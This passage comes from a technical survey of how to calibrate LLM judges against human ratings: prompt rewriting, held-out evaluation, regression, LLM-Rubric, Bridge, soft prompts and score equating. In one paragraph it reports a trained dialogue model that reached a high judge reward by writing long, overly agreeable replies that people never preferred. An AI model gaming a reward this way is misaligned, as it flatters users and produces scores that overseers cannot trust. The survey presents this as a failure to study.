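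Leaving undefined correlations out of an average rewards constant scores, as it did with the machine translation metrics. Suppose a rubric's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.6 on four dimensions and 0.3 on grammar, for an average of 0.54. If a revision makes the grammar scores constant, their correlation becomes undefined. The average then rises to 0.60 if the program skips the undefined value, but falls to 0.48 if the program counts it as 0.

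The annotated set also has to contain bad replies. If the team had collected only the four replies that people rated 5, the correlation would be undefined for every candidate. Exact agreement would be 100% for A, B and C and 50% for D. The search would have no basis for choosing C over the constant prompt, and a prompt that distinguished more finely between replies could only lower the agreement.

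### Rewriting without human ratings

Human ratings are expensive, so a team might hope to find unclear criteria by looking at where several judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from three companies. They split each rubric into smaller criteria and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite only the ones on which the judges disagreed most. They used human ratings only to evaluate the rewritten criteria.

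On news summaries, rewriting the criteria increased the judges' agreement with one another by 0.069 in Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007 in Kendall's tau). On 360 replies from Topical-Chat, the judges' rank correlation with human ratings changed by 0.005, well within chance. The correlation on those replies was slightly higher when the model instead rewrote criteria chosen at random from those it had not selected as most disputed (0.748, compared with 0.735 for the most disputed criteria).

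A clearer rubric can lead all the judges to interpret a criterion in the same wrong way. Only human ratings can show how people interpret it.

### A prompt tuned by hand on 540 items

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed a judge for about 100,000 sentences that nine models had written in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian from structured facts. The judge rated fluency and faithfulness to the facts, each from 1 to 5.

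A random sample would have consisted mostly of 5s, so the researchers used scores from a first version of the judge to find weaker sentences. Of the 540 items they selected, the first judge had given 66 a score of 1, 218 a score of 2 to 4, and 256 a score of 5. Four of the researchers rated the items without seeing the judge's scores. The team then revised the faithfulness prompt by hand, testing each version with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Once the prompt was final, they annotated another 108 held-out items, which are not used to choose or correct the judge.

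The table gives quadratic weighted kappa with the human faithfulness ratings:

| Judge | 540 tuning items | 108 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek, the judge used for tuning, got much worse on the held-out items. Kochelka and colleagues suspect that the prompt had overfitted to peculiarities of the tuning items. The sampling may also have contributed, because DeepSeek's scores helped select the items. Both the tuning and held-out sets therefore probably contain more of its mistakes than usual, and tuning could correct only those in the first set. With 108 items, chance alone could also easily have produced the drop in DeepSeek's exact agreement from 54.8% to 48.1%.

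The held-out items changed the study's main result, which concerned whether models make more mistakes when they are given false facts. DeepSeek's scores showed a penalty of 0.177 points for false facts, while those of Kimi K3, the judge the team finally chose, showed a penalty of only 0.049.

Both judges still rated fluency lower than people did, by an average of 0.50 points for Kimi and 0.72 for DeepSeek, and weighted kappa was 0.553 and 0.456 respectively. The gap varied by language, so the researchers warn against relying on absolute fluency scores or small differences between languages. On faithfulness, Kimi was about a quarter of a point more lenient than people. A general instruction to be more generous would therefore have improved the fluency scores but made the faithfulness scores worse.

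### A rubric that defaults to high scores

*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method from Amazon Web Services that divides a prompt into blocks. A model criticizes the current version and proposes changes to individual blocks, and the program keeps the best versions so far. The researchers applied it to a judge's rubric for HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant responses that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

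Scores made with the hand-written rubric had an average rank correlation of 0.555 with the human ratings across six judge models and the five dimensions. The best search raised this to 0.674. The higher figure is biased upwards because it comes from the same 400 examples the program used to choose the rubric. Acharya and colleagues note this bias for their method in general.

They also tried writing several new rubrics at once, without criticism or further rounds, and keeping the best. This gave 0.476 with one new rubric, 0.546 with five and 0.484 with ten, all below the original rubric's score. The scores fell partly because this procedure discards the original rubric. Keeping it among the candidates would have prevented any loss on the examples used to choose the best. The best of ten rubrics should beat the best of five on average, so the fall from 0.546 to 0.484 suggests roughly how much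 such runs vary by chance. Even so, the search's lead of 0.12 is about twice that fall.

The optimized rubric contains "default high" clauses. For example, the judge can give a 3 only if it names a specific claim that is clearly wrong and central to the answer. Otherwise it must give at least a 4. Under the rubric, the judge also must not lower the overall score because a response is simple or short.

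Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, so raising every score by a point would not have improved it. The clauses can only have helped by changing which responses lost points, even though they may seem to make the problem of constant scores worse. The original judge was probably marking responses down for faults that people hardly noticed, as candidate D does with missing capitals. If people deduct points only for serious errors, a judge that does the same will rank responses more as they do.

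In the eight replies, a search for the highest correlation with human ratings would select B over D, even though B gives seven of the replies a 5. B's correlation is higher because its one deduction falls on the worst reply. D makes finer distinctions and matches the human ratings more often, but it makes two bad mistakes. If the team then used B on a chatbot that never writes scrambled sentences, every score would be a 5 again. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that badly assigned rubrics might reduce the differences between scores.

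The hand-tuned faithfulness prompt has a similar rule that the score must be 5 if the judge lists no error. Kimi and DeepSeek both gave a 5 to 70.1% of the sentences. Most of these scores may be correct, but Kimi's leniency suggests the prompt led to somewhat higher scores than the human raters gave. The study did not test the rule on its own.

A team can check a "default high" rule on held-out items by comparing how often the judge and people give the top score, and by computing the correlation between their scores on only the replies that people rated 4 or 5. If the judge gives the top score far more often than people do, or the correlation is near zero, the rule has removed distinctions that people make.

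### Many candidates and few ratings

The best score in a search nearly always overstates how good that candidate is. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the prompt with the highest score on a labelled set may rank first because of favourable sampling variation.

The size of this effect can be estimated. Suppose $m$ candidate prompts all have the same true correlation $\rho$ with human ratings, and a program measures each of them on the same $n$ replies. The measured correlations have a standard deviation of roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n-1}$. Because the replies are the same, the errors of different candidates are also correlated with one another, say by $c$. The winner's measured correlation then exceeds its true value by about

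$$e_m \sqrt{1-c}\;\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

where $e_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent standard normal numbers, about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 2.32 for 60. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $c = 0.75$, the excess is:

| Rated replies | 12 candidates | 60 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

With 50 rated replies and 60 drafts, a search would show a gain of about 0.14 even if every draft were equally good. AutoCalibrate's average gains were 0.04 to 0.06, which would be weak evidence of improvement if they were measured on 50 items also used to choose the criteria. SPLICE's gain of 0.119 with 400 examples is harder to attribute to chance, although its search tested candidates over many rounds.

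The guide recommends using separate parts of the ratings to explore prompts, select among them, and evaluate the winner, which leaves fewer ratings for each stage. If a team with 100 rated replies keeps 30 for the final test, its estimate of a true correlation of 0.4 will have a standard deviation of about 0.16. That is too imprecise to detect a small improvement, but the test will usually reveal when a large apparent improvement was due to chance. The team also has to avoid changing the prompt after seeing the result, because the held-out items would then become tuning items.

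Held-out items guard against criteria that match the human ratings only by chance, but not against a change in the replies being scored. The 2023 competition team was misled by unrepresentative turns, and splitting those turns into three sets would not have helped.

### When the conversations change

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a team keeps rewriting a judge's prompt as new ratings arrive. They used 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. In each test, they gave a judge 500 turns in sequence and updated its prompt at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The mix of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214.

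One method rewrites only the rubric. A stronger model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. The program tests these twelve and the current rubric on a small batch of 5, 16 or 32 rated turns, then selects the one with the lowest mean absolute error.

With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and batches of 16, the rewritten rubric was compared with the original prompt, which was never updated. On one type of sequence, the rubric's error was 55% lower than the original prompt's shortly before the change, 78% higher right after it, and 106% higher after the next update. It fell below the original prompt's error again only after the last update, when it was 36% lower. On another type of sequence, the rewritten rubric was no worse than the original prompt in any of these periods.

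Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the update at turn 265 didn't help because the rubric had overfit to the earlier feedback, though they did not establish this. Their default settings are another reason. The program tested new rubrics on the turns that had supplied the previous update's training data, all from before turn 163, so it chose a rubric for conversations that no longer resembled the current ones.

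The error measure may have contributed too. Among constant scores, the median human rating gives the lowest mean absolute error. If most ratings in a batch are alike, a rubric that always produces that rating can have the lowest error of the rubrics compared, but it will fail when the ratings change. A team that selects prompts by absolute error should also check that the scores vary with the human ratings.

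Faster updates reduced the overall error on a third type of sequence. The error was 0.53 on the fixed schedule and 0.47 when the program rewrote the rubric each time the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4. However, the experiment assumed that a human rating was available immediately after every turn, which is rarely true in practice.

### Dropping a dimension

Sometimes no version of the prompt works well enough. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations from DailyDialog. They planned to reward the model with a judge's scores for how well its reply matched the real one in intention, style, meaning and completeness of information.

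The researchers first compared three judges with human ratings of 50 samples. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations above 0.5 for meaning and completeness. For intention and style, the correlations were only 0.34 and 0.35, even after what they call "extensive prompt engineering". They dropped both dimensions from the reward.

With 50 samples, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.56. The judge was probably better than random numbers on intention and style, but the data can't rule out that it was nearly as good on these as on the dimensions the researchers kept. People may also disagree about what a speaker intended, in which case no prompt could have reached a high correlation. Dropping the two dimensions was still sensible, because training pushes a model towards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong.

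Scores on the two remaining dimensions were also unreliable. To reduce costs, Gandhi and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B to judge replies during training, after checking that its scores on those dimensions correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. One version of the trained model reached a reward of about 1.8 out of 2 by writing long, overly agreeable replies. In a blind comparison with real human replies, annotators never preferred this version's replies, although they had preferred the untrained model's in 36.5% of cases.

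## Fitting a small statistical model to the judge's output

Instead of rewriting the prompt, a team can use *score calibration*, which fits a small statistical model to predict the human rating from the judge's output. It uses the same kind of annotated set as prompt calibration and adds almost nothing to the cost of each rating. How much it can improve the ratings depends on how much of the judge's output the statistical model receives.

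### Regression on a constant score

The simplest choice is a linear regression, which predicts the human rating as $a + bj$, where $j$ is the judge's score, and picks $a$ and $b$ to minimize the squared error. If the judge prints the same number $c$ every time, the regression minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - a - bc)^2 .$$

Here $a + bc$ is the same number for every reply, and the sum is smallest when that number equals the average human rating. The regression therefore predicts the average human rating for every reply.

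The regression can greatly reduce the measured error without separating tied replies. For example, if the judge always gives a score of 3, the default that Team 6 entered for malformed outputs, to the ten replies whose grammar people rated 4.5 on average, the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference from the human ratings, is 1.76. The regression replaces every 3 with 4.5, which cuts the RMSE by nearly half, to 0.92, but leaves all ten replies tied.

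More flexible corrections also turn a constant score into another constant. *Quantile matching* replaces each score with the human rating at the same percentile, so the judge's median score becomes the median human rating. A constant score is at the 100th percentile of its own distribution, so the usual formula gives every reply the highest human rating in the annotated set.

Even when the scores vary, correcting them one at a time rarely improves the ranking. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 correction methods on five datasets, one of them made up of multi-turn conversations. Quantile matching lowered the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 on a five-point scale. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 before and after correction. Methods that never give a lower-scored item a higher prediction can't reorder items, so their correlation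 was bound to stay the same. The other methods could reorder items but did not improve the median either.

The statistical model needs more input to rank the replies better. Suppose the judge gives all ten replies a 5 for grammar but rates their naturalness 4, 5, 4, 5, 3, 5, 2, 4, 5 and 4. If we regress the human grammar ratings on these naturalness scores, the predictions have a correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings and an RMSE of 0.47. The predictions are this accurate only because unnatural replies in this set also tend to contain errors. A stilted but flawless reply with a naturalness score of 2 would get a predicted grammar rating of 2.7.

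### Nine questions about one conversation

In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to conversations in which a user seeks help with Microsoft's cloud service Azure. They wanted to predict how satisfied a particular person would be with the whole conversation, on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 answered nine multiple-choice questions about each conversation, one per prompt. One was about overall satisfaction, and the others covered naturalness, whether the sources could answer the user's questions, three aspects of the citations, redundancy, conciseness and the number of turns.

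Hashemi and colleagues kept the probability of every permitted answer instead of the printed answer. Eight questions have four answers and one has three, so each conversation becomes a list of 35 probabilities, $x$. The probabilities can differ between two conversations even if all nine printed answers are the same. They deliberately did not rescale each question's probabilities to add up to 1. If the language model puts much of its probability on something other than a permitted answer, the fitted model can learn to give that question less weight.

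A small neural network converts this list into a prediction for rater $a$:

$$z_1 = f\big((W_1 + W_1^a)[1; x]\big), \qquad z_2 = f\big((W_2 + W_2^a)[1; z_1]\big),$$

$$\hat p_a(y \mid \text{question } i) = \text{softmax}\big((V_i + V_i^a)[1; z_2]\big).$$

The function $f$ makes each layer nonlinear, and the 1 in front of each list allows for a constant term. Softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities. All raters share the weights $W_1$, $W_2$ and $V_i$. The weights with a superscript $a$ are specific to one rater and are added to the shared weights. They can represent a rater who rarely gives a 4, or one who cares more about conciseness than others.

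Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the answers people gave,

$$-\sum \log \hat p_a(y),$$

where $y$ is the answer of rater $a$ and the sum runs over all conversations, raters and questions. If a rater answered 3 and the network had given that answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30. The network first trains on all nine questions and then only on overall satisfaction. Its final prediction is the expected score under $\hat p_a$.

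### Training and test data

GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of the 250 training conversations, using five system designs with different access to web pages about Azure. Each conversation went to three of 24 professional annotators, who also answered the nine questions. This produced 741 completed questionnaires, about 31 per annotator.

For the test, 13 of the same annotators held 223 conversations with three of the five systems and rated their own. This measures satisfaction well because the raters were the actual users.

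The training set is small for such a network. Even the smallest version the researchers considered has well over 10,000 adjustable numbers, most of them each specific to a single rater, while the training data contain at most 6,669 answers. Hashemi and colleagues limited overfitting by stopping training early. They also found reasonably good performance with 20% of the data, or about six questionnaires per rater.

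### Results on real conversations

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | RMSE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| random number from 1 to 4 | 1.43 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5's most probable answer | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5's expected score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| average of the training ratings, for every conversation | 0.82 | undefined |
| network that receives only the satisfaction question | 0.78 | 0.22 |
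| LLM-Rubric, with all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

LLM-Rubric's RMSE was below 0.5, about half that of the uncalibrated expected score. The judge's own scores had a larger error than a constant score did, although unlike a constant they contained a little information about the ranking. Correcting the satisfaction answer alone brought the error just below the constant's. Most of the improvement came from the other eight questions.

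However, the error of 0.42 and the correlation of 0.35 don't fit together. If predictions have a Pearson correlation $r$ with ratings whose standard deviation is $\sigma_h$, then

$$\text{RMSE} \ge \sigma_h\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

The satisfaction ratings in the real conversations have a standard deviation of about 0.8. With a Pearson correlation of 0.350, LLM-Rubric should have an RMSE of at least 0.75. An RMSE of 0.42 would require a correlation of at least 0.85.

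One possible explanation is that the researchers computed a correlation for each rater and averaged them. The error could then be low because the network had learned each rater's usual score, while the correlation within each rater's conversations stayed modest. But the network that received only the satisfaction question also had rater-specific weights and could have learned the same averages, yet its error was 0.78. The correlation is safer to rely on, and Hashemi and colleagues call it the more important measure. An increase from 0.14 to 0.35 is a clear gain, but a correlation of 0.35 corresponds to only about 12% of the variance in the ratings, whereas the paper's estimate, based on the RMSE, is about three quarters.

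### Predicting a rating without a useful score for it

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, show whether the method can work around an uninformative score:

| Version | RMSE | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| full LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.350 |
| no rater-specific weights | 0.60 | 0.198 |
| no training on the other questions' human answers | 0.53 | 0.226 |
| no final training on satisfaction alone | 0.49 | 0.249 |
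| satisfaction question removed from the judge's input | 0.55 | 0.287 |
| question on the presence of citations removed | 0.57 | 0.075 |
| question on redundancy removed | 0.42 | 0.348 |

A constant satisfaction score would give the network no information, so including it would be the same as leaving out the satisfaction question. Without that question, the network still reached a correlation of 0.287, twice that of the judge's expected satisfaction score (0.143).

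Redundancy is an even clearer case. When GPT-3.5 rated how free the conversation was of repetition, its expected scores had a correlation of 0.030 with the human ratings. The network predicted the same ratings from all nine answers with a correlation of 0.279. A team whose judge always gives a 5 for grammar could likewise predict human grammar ratings from the judge's answers to other questions, if people had rated grammar in the annotated set. As in the naturalness example, the prediction might measure general quality more than grammar.

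Without the citation question, the network used eight questions but had a lower correlation (0.075) than the network with only one question (0.211), which is hard to explain. With 223 conversations, a correlation between unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of 0.07, so the ranking of the questions by importance is probably unreliable.

Better answers from the judge would improve predictions much more than a better network. When Hashemi and colleagues also gave the network the rater's own answers to the other eight questions, the Pearson correlation between its predictions and that rater's satisfaction rose to 0.717. So people's satisfaction was fairly predictable from the eight qualities, but GPT-3.5 measured those qualities poorly. A current model would probably measure them better.

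### A model with five parameters

A team with only a few dozen ratings needs something simpler than a network. Maia Polo and colleagues describe the gap between people and judges with a method called Bridge. They assume that each response has an underlying quality $Z^h$, which nobody observes directly, and that people turn it into a rating by comparing it with a series of cutoffs $\alpha_1 < \alpha_2 < \dots$:

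$$P(\text{human rating} \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_k - Z^h)}}.$$

This is an *ordered logit* model. The judge follows the same kind of formula, with its own cutoffs and a distorted version of the quality:

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X.$$

The number $\beta$ stretches or compresses the scale. $X$ lists features, such as response length, that may affect judges differently from people, and $\gamma$ holds the features' weights.

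The fitting program first finds the $Z^l$ and the judge's cutoffs that most closely reproduce the judge's probability for each score. It then chooses $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the human cutoffs that make the human ratings most likely. Some of the judge's probabilities came directly from the language model, and others came from 50 sampled ratings per response.

This correction can separate replies that the judge scored the same. In the earlier example, a 5 was the judge's most likely score for both replies, with probability 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. On the model's scale, A lies 2.20 units above the judge's cutoff between 4 and 5, and B lies 0.41 above it. If people are stricter and their cutoff is 1.5 units higher, with $\beta = 1$ and no extra features, the probability of a human 5 is 0.67 for A and 0.25 for B. The most likely human rating is then 5 for A and 4 for B. A already had the higher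 expected score, and the correction only moved the boundary between the ratings.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge on two datasets with 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 human labels, and averaged the results over six judges. BigGen Bench contains responses rated on a five-point scale. The other dataset contains votes between two chatbots' answers from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. Neither test included multi-turn conversations. The researchers left out the extra features because a small training set has too little data to estimate many weights reliably.

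Researchers compared Bridge with the judge's raw probabilities and with a logistic regression that takes those probabilities as input. Both corrections beat the raw probabilities in accuracy, log-likelihood and how well the probabilities matched observed frequencies. Bridge never did worse than the regression, and on BigGen Bench it did clearly better. A likely reason is that Bridge has fewer parameters. On a five-point scale, Bridge without extra features has five (four cutoffs and one slope), while a logistic regression from five probabilities to five ratings has 24.

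If the judge's probabilities are the same for every reply, $Z^l$ is constant, and Bridge without extra features predicts the training data's mix of human ratings for every reply. With features, the predictions would vary, but only with properties such as length and formatting. They might still correlate with human ratings, because people in both datasets valued longer responses more than the judges did. A team should therefore compare such a model with one that receives only the features, to check whether the judge contributes anything.

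### How many ratings a correction needs

The number of human ratings limits how flexible the correction can be. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural one that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. With 100 rated items, the two had about the same error per item, but the linear correction matched the distribution of human ratings better. With 1,500 items, the neural correction was better on every measure.

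Very small sets of rated items may be better used as examples in the judge's prompt. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that linear rescaling fitted to fewer than about 40 rated items gave no reliable improvement, while showing the judge the same items did help. Maia Polo and colleagues found the opposite in a small comparison of examples with Bridge.

### Learning a prompt made of numbers

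LLM-Rubric and Bridge process the judge's output, whereas *soft prompt tuning* changes the judge's input. A language model converts every token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of extra embeddings that don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts them until the model gives the human rating a high probability, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

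*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) tried this on shopping chatbots, with 9,615 English turns for training and 1,941 for testing. Three people had rated each turn from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, with 5 as the best score. The judges were two Qwen 3.5 models and two Llama models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Each combination of judge and dimension had its own soft prompt of 32 embeddings, placed before a written rubric.

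Before tuning, the Qwen judges gave nearly constant scores for bias and toxicity, mostly 1s and 2s, while people's bias ratings centered on 3 and their toxicity ratings were mostly 4s and 5s. For the smallest Qwen model, tuning raised agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity. Agreement was higher after tuning than with the short written rubric in all 12 combinations of judge and dimension.

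The starting values look worse than uninformative because alpha, unlike Cohen's kappa, penalizes a constant judge for being at the wrong level. For the version of alpha based on squared differences, a constant score at a distance $\delta$ from the human average has

$$\alpha = -\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma_h^2 + \delta^2}.$$

The result is 0 if the constant equals the human average and approaches −1 as the constant moves away from it. The study used the version for ordered categories, which should behave similarly. About half of the rise from −0.76 to 0.75 could therefore have come from a better constant. Only the rise from 0 to 0.75, which is still large, required the judge to distinguish between replies.

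Improving the written prompt also fixed some of the failures. Replacing the short rubric with the longer guideline that the human annotators had used raised the larger Qwen model's alpha for toxicity from −0.398 to 0.757, and the larger Llama model's from −0.539 to 0.644, without any training. The Llama model had partly reversed the scale under the short rubric, since flipping those scores would have given an alpha of 0.391. Soft prompts did better still, but a team should try the full annotation guideline before it collects thousands of ratings.

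The larger Qwen model with soft prompts also agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three dimensions. The comparison somewhat favors the tuned model, because the GPT models received only the short rubric. The researchers also used the test data to pick the better of two training variants to report, although repeated runs of this model differed very little.

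Random embeddings sometimes improved agreement too, apparently because they disturbed the judge enough to vary its usual scores. The improvement was inconsistent, and trained embeddings did better in nearly every case. A judge whose scores start to vary after a change to its prompt has therefore not necessarily learned anything about quality.

Soft prompt tuning requires access to the model's internals, so a team can't use it with a closed model that accepts only text. It also used about 13 times as many rated items as LLM-Rubric had questionnaires. The study did not test smaller training sets, so the minimum needed is unknown.

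### Whose ratings the model learns

All these methods imitate human raters, who disagree with one another. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the items. On a five-point scale, the judge's agreement with the most common rating was 0.34 when only two people had chosen it, and 0.38 when three or four had.

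Janusko and colleagues trained their judges on the average of three ratings, rounded to a whole number. This is simple, but it can produce a target that nobody chose. If three people rate a reply 2, 5 and 5, the judge is trained to give it a 4, so a reply that divides people can get the same target as one that everybody finds fairly good.

*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) describes methods that preserve disagreement among human raters by predicting the share who would give each rating. One method looks up the judge's printed label and returns the mix of human ratings that went with that label in the training data. If the judge gives every item the same label, the method returns the same mix for every item.

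LLM-Rubric instead predicts each rater separately, and the ablation without rater-specific weights suggests that this matters. Another test on the synthetic conversations shows how much the raters differed. A network without rater-specific weights predicted one rater's satisfaction from the other raters' answers to the eight questions, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.36 with that rater's actual scores. Adjusting the predictions to the rater's use of the scale raised the correlation to 0.48.

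A team that needs one score per conversation still has to decide which raters to include and how to combine their predicted scores. Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions for a fixed group of trusted raters, but the right rule depends on the use. Lawyers searching for relevant documents, for example, might take the highest prediction so that they review any document at least one colleague would consider relevant. A new rater has no weights of their own until they have rated some conversations. The test included only raters from the training set, so it did not measure how well the shared weights alone would predict a newcomer's scores.

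### Whether the fit carries over to a new chatbot

The LLM-Rubric test also contained no new chatbot, since all three systems had contributed to the training data. The conversations were again about Azure. The test showed that a network trained on conversations with simulated users can be useful with real users, but not whether it would still be useful after a team replaces its chatbot.

The training data contained a shortcut that might fail after such a change. One of the five systems had no access to sources, so it never cited any. The researchers skipped the judge's citation questions for its conversations and entered zeros for the missing answers, so the network could identify this system from the zeros. In the synthetic data, its average satisfaction was 2.3, compared with 2.9 to 3.1 for the others. In the real conversations, it averaged 2.67, almost the same as one of the systems with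 sources (2.70). A network that had learned to give lower scores to all conversations without citations would have wrongly ranked these two systems far apart.

Tests on other data give mixed results. Janusko and colleagues applied their toxicity prompts to ToxiGen, a set of short texts that includes no shopping conversations. The soft prompts improved all four judges, but the best alpha was 0.619, and the smaller judges reached only modest agreement. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fitted a model that combines several judges' scores and tested it on data from sources not used in the fitting. When the task was to rate whether summaries stick to their source, the model's Kendall's tau with human ratings was 0.70 on summaries of conversations, compared with 0.64 for a fixed panel of judges. On news summaries, the model's tau was 0.63 and the panel's was 0.68.

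A correction can fail on mixed material even without a new system. Subasic and colleagues found that BigGen Bench, where each task has its own rubric, was the only dataset on which no method came close to the usual error. A score of 4 can be too generous on one task and too strict on another, and a single correction averages these errors. They recommend a separate correction for each rubric or dimension.

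A team can estimate the loss in advance if its annotated set covers several chatbots. It fits the model on all but one, predicts the ratings for the one left out, and repeats this for each chatbot. The team should compute the correlation separately for each chatbot, because a pooled figure can be misleading, as it was in the 2023 competition. If the correlation drops sharply for the chatbots left out, the team will need new ratings whenever it changes the system.

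## Putting different judges on one scale with 32 rated conversations

LLM-Rubric and Bridge correct one judge at a time. When a team replaces its judge, or two research groups use different judges, they can't compare the scores directly, because a 7 from one model may mean the same as an 8.5 from another. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) propose running every new judge on the same 32 human-rated conversations, called an *anchor set*. The judge's scores on these conversations then determine how to convert its other scores to the human scale.

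### Conversations rated by the people in them

The conversations come from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then each filled in a survey. *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech* (Withanage, Redcay and Espy-Wilson, 2026) combined eleven survey items into a success score from 0 to 1. The items cover how people felt during the call, how much they enjoyed it and whether they liked each other. Züfle and colleagues could compute the score for 1,636 calls. Of these, 91 were highly successful (0.9 or above), 35 were unsuccessful (0.6 or below), and 1,510 (92%) fell in between.

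Four open models judged the calls, scoring each from 0 to 10 without rated examples. Three could work from either the audio or the transcript. The table shows each judge with its best prompt. "General pairs" are 1,000 pairs of calls whose success scores differ by more than 0.1, and "high–low pairs" match every highly successful call with every unsuccessful one.

| Judge and input | Rank correlation | General pairs | High–low pairs |
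|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 0.32 | 66.3% | 93.6% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, transcript | 0.21 | 63.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 0.28 | 62.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 0.24 | 66.4% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 0.09 | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, transcript | 0.24 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | 0.20 | 62.1% | 86.6% |
| always choosing the longer transcript | – | 61.3% | 83.2% |

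Most of the apparent difference between an accuracy of 94% and a correlation of 0.24 comes from the choice of pairs. If the scores followed a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.32 would order about two thirds of the general pairs correctly and about 85% of the high–low pairs. A team comparing two decent chatbots should expect results closer to those for the general pairs, where no judge reached 70% and the best was only five points ahead of the length baseline. Length is a useful predictor because successful calls had more turns and longer ones, as Withanage and colleagues found.

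Showing a judge both conversations at once did not reliably help. Qwen3.5-27B reached 91.0% accuracy on the high–low pairs this way, hardly more than when it scored each conversation separately. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. Since every high–low pair appeared in both orders, a judge that always picks the first conversation is right exactly half the time.

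### Matching the mean and the standard deviation

Let $m_h$ and $s_h$ be the mean and standard deviation of the human scores on the anchor set, and $m_j$ and $s_j$ those of the judge's scores on the same conversations. A straight line $t(c) = a + bc$ with a positive slope $b$ changes the judge's mean to $a + b\,m_j$ and its standard deviation to $b\,s_j$. Setting these equal to the human values gives

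$$b = \frac{s_h}{s_j}, \qquad a = m_h - \frac{s_h}{s_j}\,m_j,$$

and therefore

$$t(c) = m_h + \frac{s_h}{s_j}\,(c - m_j).$$

A score one standard deviation above the judge's average becomes one standard deviation above the human average. The human scores in the study's anchor set average 0.785, with a standard deviation of 0.094. Suppose one judge averages 6.5 on these conversations with a standard deviation of 1.5, and another averages 8.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. An 8 from the first judge becomes 0.88, well above the human average, while an 8 from the second becomes 0.75, slightly below it.

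Educational testers have long used this formula, called linear equating, to compare students who took different versions of an exam. Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, reserves the word equating for tests built to the same specification. When tests differ in content, the same calculation is called linking, and the resulting scores are similar but not interchangeable. Two judges whose scores each correlate weakly with human ratings are closer to this second case. After calibration, their scores have the same average and spread, but the judges can still disagree about which conversations were good.

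The formula is also a poor way to predict the human score of one conversation. If the judge's Pearson correlation with people is $r$, the average squared error after matching is

$$2\,s_h^2\,(1 - r),$$

while giving every conversation the average human score has an average squared error of $s_h^2$. Matching has the smaller error only if $r$ is above 0.5, and none of the judges came close to that. With $r = 0.32$, the typical error is 0.110 after matching and 0.094 for the constant. A regression would reach 0.089, but its predictions would have less than a third of the human spread. Züfle and colleagues wanted the judges' score distributions to match the human one, and for that purpose a regression is a bad choice.

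### Measuring the distance between two sets of scores

They measured success with the *Wasserstein distance*, also called the earth mover's distance. Imagine the judge's scores as a pile of earth along the scale, with a tall heap wherever many conversations got the same score. The distance is the least work needed to reshape this pile into the human one, counting how much earth has to move and how far. For two lists of $n$ scores, it is enough to sort both lists and average the differences:

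$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| j_{(i)} - h_{(i)} \right|,$$

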